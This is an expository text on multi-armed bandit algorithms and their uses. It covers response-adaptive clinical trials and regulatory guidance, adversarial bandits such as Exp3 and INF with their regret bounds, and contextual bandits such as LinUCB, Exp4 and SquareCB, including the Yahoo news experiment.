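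A trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment can preserve its statistical power by protecting the control group. Suppose a trial has 400 patients, a control treatment that cures 40% and three new drugs, the best of which cures 60%. With 100 patients on each treatment, the power to distinguish the best drug from the control is 82%, without correcting for testing three drugs. If the trial moves half of the patients on the two weaker drugs to the best one, power rises to 92%. If it also moves 70 control patients to the best drug, power falls to 56%. Keeping those 70 patients on the control avoids this loss but results in 14 fewer cures on average. Villar, Bowden and Wason propose a similar design, which reserves a fixed share of patients for the control and applies the Gittins index to the rest.

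A trial can cap the probability of assigning any treatment at, say, 90%. This guarantees some new data on every treatment, and an early run of bad luck can't exclude one altogether. But a fixed cap makes regret grow in proportion to the number of patients, because one in ten patients still gets the worse treatment even when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

**Weighted estimators** remove the bias by dividing each result by the probability with which the patient got that treatment. Suppose the first of two patients gets a treatment that cures half of all patients. The second gets it with probability 90% if the first recovers and 10% otherwise. The treatment's ordinary success rate averages 40%. The weighted estimate, which takes the average over both patients and counts zero for anyone on another treatment, averages 50%. But if the first patient doesn't recover and the second gets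 the treatment and does, the second's recovery counts ten times and the estimated success rate is 500%. Setting a minimum probability for every treatment limits such extremes but gives the worse treatment to more patients.

### I-SPY 2

Robertson and colleagues note that several prominent recent trials use Bayesian adaptive randomisation as a main feature. One of the best known is I-SPY 2, which opened in 2010 and tests drugs given before surgery for early breast cancer. It is a platform trial, in which several drugs share one control group and can enter or leave at different times. The outcome is whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery, so results arrive within months.

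About one patient in five gets standard chemotherapy. The others are randomly assigned an experimental treatment, with probabilities that depend on how likely each treatment is to beat the standard one for that patient's type of tumour. A treatment graduates when the model's estimate of its chance of success in a later 300-patient trial is at least 85%.

Hope Rugo and colleagues reported one such graduation in 2016. I-SPY 2 had assigned 72 patients to standard chemotherapy plus veliparib and carboplatin, and 44 to the control group during the same period. For triple-negative tumours, which lack the three receptors that doctors usually target, the estimated rate of complete response was 51% with the two added drugs and 26% without them. The 95% probability intervals were wide, at 36–66% and 9–43%.

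A trial with fixed randomisation, BrighTNess, then tested the combination on 634 patients with such tumours. The response rate was 53% with both drugs and 31% with neither, close to the estimates from I-SPY 2. But it was 58% with carboplatin alone, so veliparib had added nothing. I-SPY 2 couldn't have detected this because it had no group on carboplatin alone. Adaptive allocation wasn't the reason that group was missing, but a successful arm in a small platform trial still needs a confirmatory trial to catch such problems.

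### The dispute over adaptive randomisation

Supporters argue that a trial's results should be used to benefit its own patients. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) simulates a 2001–2002 trial of treatments for opioid addiction, with bandit allocation in place of simple randomisation. It estimates that at least 50% more patients would have been treated successfully, and that the trial would still have identified the better treatment with high confidence. However, the two treatments had very different success rates, which is when adaptive allocation helps most.

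Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, who are among the leading critics of adaptive randomisation, argue that with success-or-failure outcomes it may have no substantial advantage unless the new treatment is much better than the old one. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* summarises their argument, which Ying Yuan and Guosheng Yin support. Donald Berry, a designer of the I-SPY 2 trial, rejects their conclusion. Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman dispute the ethical argument for adaptive randomisation in two-arm trials.

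Robertson and colleagues take a position between the two, arguing that many of the standard objections apply to particular allocation rules and not to the whole method. A rule can be designed for power instead of cures, for example, and a suitable analysis can control false positives. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the method because of the Michigan trial, whose urn started with only two balls. It is less helpful to a doctor who wants to adapt the allocation to cure more patients in the trial, because the rules that do this best also reduce power the most.

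With two treatments, the critics of adaptive allocation seem to have the better case. In the trial with cure rates of 57% and 43%, it gained 11 cures but reduced power by 19 percentage points. For a common disease, a wrong conclusion could affect many thousands of later patients. Shifting patients very early can also send more of them to the worse treatment, B, which would be ahead about 15% of the time after 40 patients. Equal randomisation with a planned option to stop early is a simpler way to protect patients. Adaptive allocation is more useful when there are several treatments and a protected control group, or when the disease is so rare that the trial includes a large share of everyone who will ever have it.

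*Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) attributes the continuing reluctance to use bandits in trials to lost statistical power and difficult analysis. It proposes a design that separates the two aims by stage, with an entirely exploratory final phase.

### What regulators ask for

The main international guidance on adaptive trials is still a draft. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulators, endorsed the text for consultation in June 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). FDA lists it as non-binding and not for implementation. It covers confirmatory trials, which aim to establish that a treatment works. Under the draft, sponsors should justify any adaptive design against simpler alternatives. RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes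 to ICH E20* reports one industry objection that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to trials that don't adapt.

The draft permits response-adaptive randomisation but treats time trends as perhaps its most serious problem. Sponsors should consider how long the trial will last and how likely care is to change during it, for instance in a fast-moving epidemic. They can, for example, change the proportions only once or a few times and combine the stages using weights fixed in advance. The draft also warns that a trial may abandon the treatment with the lower success rate before collecting enough data to tell whether it has fewer side effects. The current proportions should also be kept secret, because anyone who learns them can guess which treatment is ahead.

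The same principles apply to Bayesian designs, so a sponsor who uses one still has to show that the trial limits false conclusions. The FDA published a separate draft on Bayesian methods in January 2026.

The FDA's draft guidance on adaptive designs discourages deterministic rules, such as giving the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other one after a failure. Doctors who can predict the next assignment may let that influence, even unintentionally, which patient they enrol next. This objection also applies to UCB and the Gittins index, but much less to Thompson sampling.

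## A casino that sets its own payouts (adversarial rewards)

A doctor who can predict the next assignment may unintentionally bias a trial. If whoever predicts a player's choices also sets the rewards, the player can lose everything. In *Gambling in a rigged casino*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) imagined a casino whose owner sets each slot machine's payout in each round to any value between 0 and 1.

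The owner need not be malicious. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), the journal version, gives the example of sending data packets through a network, where the cost of each route changes in ways that no simple probability model describes. A malicious owner can't cause regret by paying nothing, because if no machine ever pays, the player loses nothing by choosing one over another. For the player to have regret, at least one machine has to pay well.

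### Why the player has to randomise

Suppose the casino has two machines and the owner always knows which one the player will pick next. Each round, the owner sets that machine to pay 0 and the other to pay 1. After T rounds the player has earned nothing. The two machines' payouts add up to T, so always playing the better one would have earned at least T/2, and the player's regret is therefore at least T/2.

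The owner can work out a deterministic player's whole run in advance, without watching the game, because each choice depends only on earlier payouts, which the owner sets. Suppose A pays only in even rounds and B only in odd rounds. UCB1 tries A and then B, and gets nothing from either. Both sample means are zero, so it next picks whichever machine it has played less. If it breaks ties in favour of A, it alternates between them forever and never gets paid.

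A player who tosses a coin in every round earns T/2 on average from the same payouts, as much as either machine alone would pay. But if A always pays 1 and B always pays 0, tossing a coin also has an expected regret of T/2. The player therefore has to learn from the payouts while staying unpredictable.

Even then, low regret guarantees only about as much as the best single machine would have paid. With the alternating payouts that is T/2, although a player who spotted the pattern could earn T. No algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best sequence of choices. If the owner tosses a fair coin each round to decide which machine pays, every player earns T/2 on average, while the best sequence in hindsight earns T. If every machine pays badly over the whole run, even a player with no regret earns very little.

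### Estimating payouts the player never sees

To compare the machines, the player needs to estimate what each would have paid, but sees only one payout per round. Exp3 makes these estimates by importance weighting, as the weighted estimators for clinical trials do. Suppose the player picks a machine with probability 0.2 and it would pay 0.6. If the player picks it, the estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and otherwise it is 0. The average estimate is 0.2 · 3 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.6, the true payout. The estimate is unbiased for any payout and any positive probability, even if the payouts in different rounds are unrelated.

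The version of Exp3 with the simplest proof applies this to the shortfall, the amount by which a reward falls short of 1. Each round runs as follows:

1. The player picks an arm at random, choosing arm a with probability p(a).
2. The estimated shortfall of the chosen arm is (1 − reward)/p(a). For every other arm it is 0.
3. Each arm's weight becomes exp(−η · S(a)), where S(a) is its total estimated shortfall so far. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities for the next round.

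The learning rate η determines how strongly the player reacts to each payout. Step 3 is equivalent to weighting arms exponentially by their estimated total reward, because that total is t − S(a) after t rounds, and t cancels since it is the same for every arm.

The table shows two rounds with two machines, A and B, and a learning rate of 0.5. That rate is far too high for a long game, but it makes the changes easy to see. The player picks A in the first round and gets nothing, then picks B in the second and gets 0.6.

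| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Estimated shortfall in round 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 0 |
| Weight after round 1 | e⁻¹ = 0.368 | 1 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Estimated shortfall in round 2 | 0 | 0.4/0.731 = 0.547 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.368 | 0.761 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0.326 | 0.674 |

B becomes less likely after round 2, although it paid more than A had, because in this version an arm's weight never rises, and only a payout of 1 leaves the chosen arm's weight unchanged. A rarely chosen arm regains probability as the shortfalls of the more frequently chosen arm add up. If the player had picked A in round 2 and got 0.6, A's estimated shortfall would have been 0.4/0.269 = 1.49 and its probability would have fallen to 0.149. Dividing by the arm's probability gives more weight to each payout from a rarely chosen arm, since each one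 has to represent more rounds.

### The regret bound

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which is K at the start. Write ŝ(a) for an arm's estimated shortfall in the current round. The round multiplies the sum by Σ p(a) · exp(−η · ŝ(a)). Because e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for any x that isn't negative, this factor is at most

1 − η · Σ p(a) · ŝ(a) + (η²/2) · Σ p(a) · ŝ(a)².

Only the chosen arm contributes to either sum. In Σ p(a) · ŝ(a), its probability cancels, leaving the player's actual shortfall. In Σ p(a) · ŝ(a)², it cancels only partly, leaving at most 1/p(a). The player picks arm a with probability p(a), so each arm adds at most p(a) · 1/p(a) = 1 to the average, and the K arms together add at most K.

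After T rounds, the logarithm of the sum of weights is therefore on average at most

ln K − η · (player's total shortfall) + η²KT/2.

It is also at least the logarithm of the best arm's own weight, which is −η times that arm's total estimated shortfall. The estimates are unbiased, so this averages −η times the true total. Combining the two limits gives

pseudo-regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

A low learning rate makes (ln K)/η large because the player is slow to abandon bad arms. A high one makes ηKT/2 large because the player reacts to noise in the estimates. The best compromise is η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), for which

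pseudo-regret ≤ √(2TK ln K).

For three machines and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is 0.0086 and the bound is 257. If the player could see every machine's payout, the factor K in the noise term would disappear, and the same argument would give a bound of √(2T ln K), or 148.

The original Exp3 estimates rewards instead of shortfalls and sometimes picks an arm uniformly at random. This forced exploration keeps every p(a) well above zero. The proof for rewards relies on this because the corresponding inequality for eˣ fails when x is large. Auer and colleagues prove a bound of 2.63√(TK ln K), or 477 in this example. If the player knows that no machine will pay more than g in total, g can replace T. If no machine pays more than 100 over the 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 48.

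A player who doesn't know the horizon can use a learning rate of √(ln K / (tK)) in round t. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that this raises the bound only to 2√(TK ln K). Recomputing every probability each round is slow when there are many arms. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) reduces the expected computing time per round to a constant, however many arms there are, without raising the bound's coefficient of 2. Exp4 applies the same exponential weighting to policies instead of arms.

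### The lower bound and the missing logarithm

The lower bound of order √(KT) for fixed success rates also applies here, because the owner can choose fixed rates. Auer and colleagues have the owner pick one machine at random to pay 1 with probability ½ + ε, where ε is about √(K/T), while the others pay 1 with probability ½. The player can't reliably find the better machine within T rounds.

"The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem" proves that for any algorithm playing K machines over T rounds, some payouts cause regret of at least √(KT)/20, provided that T is at least K. For three machines and 10,000 rounds that is about 9, although the more precise formula in the proof gives 19. This doesn't contradict UCB1's logarithmic regret, which assumes that the gaps between the machines' average payouts stay fixed as T grows. Here the owner picks smaller gaps for longer horizons.

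Exp3's bound exceeds this rate by a factor of √(ln K). In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, closed the gap with an algorithm called INF (Implicitly Normalized Forecaster). In terms of shortfalls, it picks each arm with probability

p(a) = (η · (S(a) − C))^(−q),

where q is a number above 1 and C is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Exp3 is a special case of the same scheme, with an exponential function in place of the power.

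A power falls much more slowly than an exponential. Suppose there are two arms and one trails the other by an estimated 10/η. Exp3 picks the trailing arm about once in 22,000 rounds, while INF with q = 2 picks it about once in 120. INF therefore has less noisy estimates of the arms that seem bad. For q = 2, the two terms of the regret bound change from (ln K)/η and ηKT/2 to 2√K/η and η√K·T. The best η then gives a bound of 2√(2KT), which has no ln K factor.

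This improves the rate at which the bound grows, but doesn't always lower the bound. For three machines and 10,000 rounds, 2√(2KT) is 490, nearly twice Exp3's bound. It is lower than Exp3's only with at least 55 machines. The constant in the original proof was much larger. With q = 1.5, Audibert and Bubeck obtained 15√(KT), or about 2,600 in this example. *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (2018) later built on INF to create Tsallis-INF.

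### Exp3 and UCB1 on the three page designs

Exp3's bound also applies to the sign-up page with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the table compares it with the results for UCB1. As before, the estimates ignore noise. For Exp3 they are (ln 3)/η, where η is the learning rate set for the horizon.

| Regret | 10,000 visitors | 360,000 visitors | 1,000,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3's guarantee | 257 | 1,540 | 2,567 |
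| UCB1's original guarantee | 1,107 | 1,537 | 1,660 |
| Exp3, estimated | 128 | 770 | 1,284 |
| UCB1, estimated | 150 | 335 | 380 |

For 10,000 visitors, Exp3 has a much better guarantee, even though it allows success rates to change in any way. UCB1's guarantee becomes the better one only at about 360,000 visitors. But UCB1's original guarantee is too loose to show that a website with fewer visitors should use Exp3. With the more careful proof, UCB1 moves ahead at about 12,000 visitors, and in the estimates without noise, it does so at a little over 20,000.

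The difference matters at longer horizons, because UCB1's regret grows logarithmically on this problem, while Exp3's grows in proportion to √T because its learning rate has to be low enough for the worst case. Audibert and Bubeck note that their versions of Exp3 and INF have regret of at least order √(KT) even if one arm always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. An owner with a million visitors who is sure that the success rates are fixed would lose several hundred sign-ups by using Exp3. If the owner isn't sure, only Exp3's guarantee of 2,567 still holds.

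### Bad luck in a single run

Exp3's bound limits average regret, but the regret of a single run can be much higher because Exp3 divides each observed shortfall by p(a). Suppose a player with three machines, 10,000 rounds and the recommended learning rate of 0.0086 picks a machine that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked, and it pays nothing. The machine's estimated shortfall for that round is 1,000, which divides its weight by about 5,000. If the owner then makes it the best machine, the player may take a very long time to notice.

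Forced exploration alone doesn't solve this. Auer and colleagues calculate that the original Exp3 could still have regret of order T^(3/4) in an unlucky run, which for 10,000 rounds is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants. Their remedy, Exp3.P, adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for arms it is less likely to pick. It still has to pick arms uniformly at random some of the time, which wastes rounds if many arms are bad.

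*Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) shows that a small change to the estimate is enough. Its algorithm, Exp3-IX, divides the shortfall by p(a) + γ instead of p(a), where γ is half the learning rate. For the machine with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimated shortfall is then 189 instead of 1,000, and the machine's weight falls by a factor of five instead of 5,000. No single payout can reduce a weight by more than a factor of e², or about 7.4.

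The new estimates are biased, with an average of p(a)/(p(a) + γ) times the true shortfall. They make every arm look slightly better than it is, especially rarely chosen arms. This encourages the player to try neglected arms, much as the margin in UCB1 does. IX stands for "implicit exploration", which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes as "merely pretending to explore", because the player biases the estimates instead of the choices.

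Neu proves that, with high probability, no machine's total estimated shortfall exceeds its true total by much, which leads to a bound on the regret of an individual run. For three machines and 10,000 rounds, with the algorithm set for 95% confidence, the bound is about 990. The best earlier bound, for Exp3.P, was about 1,800.

In Neu's experiment, eight of ten arms succeeded half the time and a ninth succeeded 60% of the time. The tenth succeeded 40% of the time for the first 500,000 rounds and 90% for the next 500,000, which made it the best arm overall. Over 50 runs at each of many learning rates, Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P and adapted to the change more reliably than Exp3. In several experiments, Exp3-IX played every arm roughly √T times in T rounds, although the algorithm doesn't force exploration. Neu left open whether that much exploration is necessary.

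### A casino that reacts to the player

So far the owner could have fixed every payout before the first round. Adapting payouts to the player's choices makes a difference only if the player randomises, because the owner can predict a deterministic player's choices from the start. Exp3's bound on pseudo-regret still holds against an adaptive owner, but low regret no longer means the player has done well, as with the shop that discounted a new product.

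Suppose every machine pays 1, except in the round after the player picks A, when no machine pays anything. A player who always picks A earns 1 in total but has zero regret, because in each round every other machine would have paid the same. A player who always picked B would have earned T over T rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that an algorithm can achieve low regret this way, by making the alternatives look bad.

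They propose a different measure, policy regret, which compares the player with someone who really did pick the same arm every time and got the payouts that this would have caused:

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ xₜ(a, …, a) − E[ Σₜ xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ].

Here xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the reward in round t after the choices a₁ to aₜ. In the example, always picking A has a policy regret of T − 1. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals pseudo-regret.

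No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive owner. Suppose there are two machines, and the owner works out which one the player is more likely to pick first. If the player does pick it, neither machine ever pays again, so nothing the player learns can help. Otherwise, both machines pay 1 in every later round. The player will pick that machine at least half of the time and earn nothing after the first round, while someone who always picked the other machine would have earned 1 in every later round.

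The player is better off if the owner's memory is limited, so that payouts depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices. To charge for switching arms, for example, the owner needs to remember only the previous choice. Arora and colleagues group the rounds into blocks, play the same arm throughout each block and give Exp3 only the block's average reward. After the first m rounds of a block, the payouts are the same as if the player had always played that arm.

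With blocks of length τ, Exp3 makes T/τ decisions, each affecting τ rounds, so its regret is of order τ · √(T/τ) = √(τT). The rounds at the start of each block add at most mT/τ. Setting τ to order T^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). The algorithm doesn't need to know m. Arora and colleagues couldn't say whether this rate was the best possible, but Ofer Dekel and three co-authors proved in 2014 that it is, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the owner's only reaction is to charge for switching.

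*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that low regret and low policy regret can also be incompatible. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move.

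| The player always | Average reward | Regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defects | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The figures are for a long game. Defecting would have earned more in any single round, so a player with low regret must almost always defect. The opponent then almost always defects too, and the player earns only about 0.2 per round. Exp3 would learn to defect here. If an opponent retaliates or rewards cooperation, policy regret is the better measure.

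### From low regret to equilibrium

Ordinary regret remains useful for its link to game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for choosing actions, that guarantees at least a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. The row player's guaranteed payoff is called the value of the game. Auer and colleagues show that a row player who uses Exp3 does almost as well without knowing the rules, as long as they know how many actions they have and the range of the payoffs.

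This is because the strategy that guarantees the value is a weighted average of fixed actions, so the best fixed action earns at least as much against the opponent's actual choices. The row player's average payoff is therefore at least the value minus the average regret. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's bound on that average regret is 0.017.

If both players have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Let u be the row player's average payoff, and suppose neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no row earns more than u + ε against the column player's average play, and no column holds the row player below u − ε against the row player's average play. So if both players adopted their average play as a fixed strategy, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching.

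In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If both players use Exp3 for 10,000 rounds, each must show heads between about 47% and 53% of the time on average over the whole game. Each player's probability of showing heads may still keep cycling around one half from round to round.

In games with more players, or where interests partly coincide, the result is weaker. If every player has low regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions where no player would gain on average by switching to a single fixed action while the others played as before, which means that no player has regret.

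Suppose two friends want to meet and alternate between two cafés, always choosing the same one on the same day. They meet every day, but if one of them stuck to a single café, they would meet only every other day, so neither has any regret. If each chose independently with the same average frequencies, they would meet only half the time. In such games, the players' average strategies, taken separately, may not form an equilibrium with the same payoffs as the original play, so we have to look at the combinations they actually played.

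A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. Two players who both use Exp3 will therefore end up with about 0.2 each per round, although each could have had 0.6 if both had cooperated.

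## News articles chosen for each visitor (contextual rewards)

In the casino, low regret means earning almost as much as the best single machine. On a news website, the best single article can be a poor standard. Suppose the site has two articles, and half of its visitors are young. The table shows how often each group clicks.

| | Sports article | Finance article |
|---|---|---|
| Younger visitors | 8% | 2% |
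| Older visitors | 2% | 6% |
| All visitors | 5% | 4% |

UCB1 and Exp3 would both learn to show nearly every visitor the sports article, which gets 5,000 clicks from 100,000 visitors. Showing sports to younger visitors and finance to older ones gets 7,000. A site that always shows sports has no regret against the best single article, but it gets 2,000 fewer clicks than it would by choosing articles based only on age group.

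### Policies and the cost of separate bandits

Write π(x) for the arm that a policy π picks in context x, which here is the visitor's age group. Let μ(π) be the average reward of a policy over all visitors, and let Π be the set of policies the player wants to compete with. Then

regret = T · (highest μ(π) of any policy in Π) − expected total reward.

Despite the similar name, this is not the policy regret used against an adaptive casino.

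With two age groups, the site can run a separate copy of UCB1 for each. Slivkins shows that the total regret of these copies is at most of order √(KT · C · ln T), where C is the number of contexts. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, that is about 630 clicks for two articles, two groups and 100,000 visitors. But ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 contexts, with only about 98 visitors each, and the bound rises to 14,300 clicks, twice as many as the best rule in the example would get. With 20 features there are over a million contexts, so most visitors are the first in their context. The separate copies can't use what they learned from other visitors, even those who differ in only one feature.

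If the only feature is a number such as age, the site can divide it into bands and run a separate bandit for each. Narrower bands group more similar people but leave fewer visitors for each bandit. If click rates change only gradually with age, the best band width gives regret of order T^(2/3). This method doesn't extend well to many features, because six features with ten bands each already make a million combinations.

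### LinUCB and linear rewards

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB, which assumes that an article's click rate is a weighted sum of the visitor's features. The weights are unknown and can differ between articles. For each visitor, the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates every article's weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights slightly towards zero.
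2. It predicts the visitor's click rate for each article and adds a margin for uncertainty.
3. It shows the article with the highest total and updates that article's estimates.

If x is the visitor's list of d features, the index of an article is

x · θ̂ + α · √(xᵀA⁻¹x), with θ̂ = A⁻¹b.

Here A is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over everyone who has seen the article, b is the sum of each person's features multiplied by their reward, and α sets how much LinUCB explores. If the features only record which of several groups a visitor belongs to, the margin is α/√(n+1), where n is the number of people in that group who have seen the article. LinUCB then behaves much like running UCB separately for each group.

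The advantage comes from features that different visitors share. Suppose the features are a constant and a score from 0 to 1 for interest in sport, and the article has been shown to 50 people with a score of 0 and 50 with a score of 1. The margin is 0.14α for a visitor from either group, but 0.10α for a visitor with a score of 0.5. LinUCB fits a straight line, and both groups help to locate its midpoint, so the margin is smallest there even though no viewer has had that score, and a separate bandit for that score would have no data.

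With separate weights for each article, regret is of order √(KdT), up to logarithmic factors. If all articles share one set of weights, it is of order √(dT). For the ten yes-or-no features plus a constant, √(KdT) is about 1,480, compared with 14,300 for a separate bandit for each combination of features. For 95% confidence, the theoretical value of α is 2.36, which makes even the smaller margin in the example 23 percentage points, far more than most click rates. Because the theoretical value is often too cautious, Li and colleagues tune α instead.

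### Exp4 and sets of policies

A site that doesn't trust any model of click rates can list some policies and try to do nearly as well as the best of them. Exp4 keeps a weight for each policy. It shows an article with a probability equal to the fraction of the total weight on policies that recommend it for the current visitor. It divides the observed shortfall by that probability, as Exp3 does, and uses the result to lower the weight of every policy that recommended the article.

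The player could treat each policy as an arm of Exp3, but this would waste information. With N = 1,000 policies, two articles and 100,000 visitors, Exp3's bound of √(2TN ln N) is 37,200. In Exp4, policies that recommend the same article learn from the same click, so the noise depends on the number of articles. The bound becomes

√(2TK ln N),

or about 1,660. A thousand times as many policies would raise it only to 2,350. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) classes Exp4 as an adversarial algorithm because it needs no assumption about how rewards arise.

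But the choice of policies matters. If the list includes every possible rule for 1,024 contexts, ln N is 710 and the bound is 16,800, so the player is no better off than with a separate bandit for each context. If the list leaves out every good rule, low regret against it doesn't mean the player did well. Exp4 also has to update the weight of every policy in every round, which is too slow for a large set.

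A site may also be unsure whether to group its visitors by age, region or device. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi run a set of Exp3 copies for each possible grouping and use Exp4 to choose among the groupings. The regret bound is then of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. Exp4 has to keep showing some articles at random, because a grouping with little weight would otherwise get hardly any usable feedback.

When rewards are stochastic, the player can search a large set of policies without listing them. Suppose the site showed a visitor the sports article with probability ½ and the visitor clicked. Importance weighting gives an estimated reward of 2 for sports and 0 for finance. Once every past visitor has such estimates for all articles, finding the policy with the highest total estimated reward is a standard machine-learning problem called cost-sensitive classification, and software for it already exists.

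The simplest method picks articles at random for a trial period, calls the classification software once and then follows the policy it returns. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), like that of explore-then-commit. *Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that achieves the √(KT ln N) rate, apart from logarithmic factors, with roughly √(KT/ln N) calls, or about 170 for the two articles, 100,000 visitors and 1,000 policies. An earlier algorithm had the same regret but was efficient only in theory.

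Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an algorithm for two arms that can handle an infinite set of policies. It picks arms at random for a number of rounds of order √T, then treats policies that agreed on every context so far as a single policy and runs a version of Exp4 on the resulting finite set. For policy sets of limited complexity, such as linear rules, its regret has about the same order as that of a player who sees both arms' rewards every round.

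### SquareCB and regression models

Exact classification is computationally intractable even for some simple sets of policies, so practical versions of these algorithms rely on shortcuts. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) uses regression instead, which is usually easier. Its algorithm, SquareCB, works with any method that predicts rewards from features and improves as data arrive, including a neural network. SquareCB assumes that one of the models the method can represent gives the true average reward for every context and arm.

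For each visitor, SquareCB predicts the click rate of every article. An article whose prediction is lower than the best by some gap gets the probability

1 / (K + γ · gap),

and the article with the best prediction gets whatever probability is left. The algorithm then draws an article and passes the result to the regression method. With predicted click rates of 6%, 5% and 2% and γ = 200, the probabilities are 71%, 20% and 9%. The right γ grows with √T. For a run a hundred times as long, it would be 2,000, and the probabilities would be 94%, 4% and 1%.

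If the predictions are correct, this rule loses little, because each worse article costs at most gap/(γ · gap) = 1/γ per round on average. If they are wrong, the player still shows every article sometimes, so the errors eventually appear in the data. Foster and Rakhlin turn this into an inequality that holds in every round:

expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared error of the prediction for the chosen arm).

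If the regression method keeps its total squared error below S, summing over the rounds bounds regret by 2KT/γ + γS/4. The γ that minimizes this bound gives regret of order √(KTS). For a finite set of models, S is of order the logarithm of the number of models. For linear models, S is of order d · ln(T/d), so SquareCB's regret is of order √(dKT ln(T/d)). When articles share weights, this is worse than LinUCB's rate by a factor of about √K, but SquareCB can use many more kinds of model, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses which visitors arrive.

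The probability formula comes from a 1999 paper by Naoki Abe and Philip Long, which contains essentially the first formulation of the contextual bandit problem. Later researchers largely forgot the technique. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) derives nearly the same formula from the classification methods by identifying which parts of them a correct reward model would make unnecessary.

More flexible models take longer to learn. If click rates can vary with d features in any gradual way, the lowest achievable regret grows as T^((1+d)/(2+d)). For ten features this is T^(11/12), which is nearly linear in T. For neural networks with suitably limited weights, it is T^(3/4). A large gap between the arms doesn't necessarily help. Foster and Rakhlin construct sets of at most √(2T) models, with two arms and a gap of ¼ in every context, for which any algorithm has regret of at least √T/16 on some problem.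 Logarithmic regret like UCB1's is possible for linear models, but not for rich sets of models in general.

### What a wrong model costs

Suppose an article's click rate is 2% among young visitors, 8% among the middle-aged and 2% among the old. A straight line fitted to these three rates is flat at 4%. If a second article gets 5% from everybody, LinUCB will eventually show the second article to all visitors and lose three clicks per hundred middle-aged people. If the groups are equally large, that is 1,000 clicks per 100,000 visitors. More data won't help, because the site needs a feature that identifies the middle-aged.

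Foster and Rakhlin show that if the best available model is wrong by at most ε for any context and arm, SquareCB's regret rises by at most order ε · √K · T. With three articles, 100,000 visitors and an error of one percentage point, the bound on this increase is about 1,700 clicks, ignoring constants. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a bound of the same form. In both, the right γ depends on ε, which a website will rarely know.

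Exp4 and the classification methods don't need a correct reward model. Their guarantees are relative to the best policy on the list, which may itself be poor. A wrong model can also be harmless if it still identifies the best article for each visitor. According to Slivkins, LinUCB works well in practice even when rewards aren't linear.

### Yahoo's front page

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on choosing the main story for Yahoo's front page from a changing pool of articles supplied by editors. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, the site had picked the story at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. They tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million of these visits from one day and tested it on about 36 million from a later week.

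They started with over 1,000 facts about each user, including gender, age band, location and past activity on Yahoo's sites. Using older data, they reduced these to six numbers: five scores for how closely the user matched each of five groups with similar tastes, and a constant. They also described each article by six numbers. One version of LinUCB used only the user's six numbers and learned separate weights for each article. A hybrid version added the 36 products of one user number and one article number, with weights shared by all articles, so that clicks on one article could improve predictions for another.

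The table shows click rates relative to choosing articles at random. These rates cover only the part of the traffic where the site would always show the article with the highest estimated click rate. It would explore on the rest.

| Algorithm | Learning from all the data | Learning from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy without features | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| UCB without features | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| A separate UCB for each of the five groups | 1.78 | 1.40 |
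| LinUCB with separate weights | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| Hybrid LinUCB | 1.73 | 1.48 |

With all the data, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy without features. It also beat 1.62, the highest rate that any method without features could have reached in hindsight. But five separate copies of UCB did almost as well, so most of the gain came from knowing the visitor's group. The linear model added little because its six features described little more than group membership. Sharing information between articles mattered when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, hybrid LinUCB got 20% more clicks than ε-greedy and about 6% more than separate copies of UCB.

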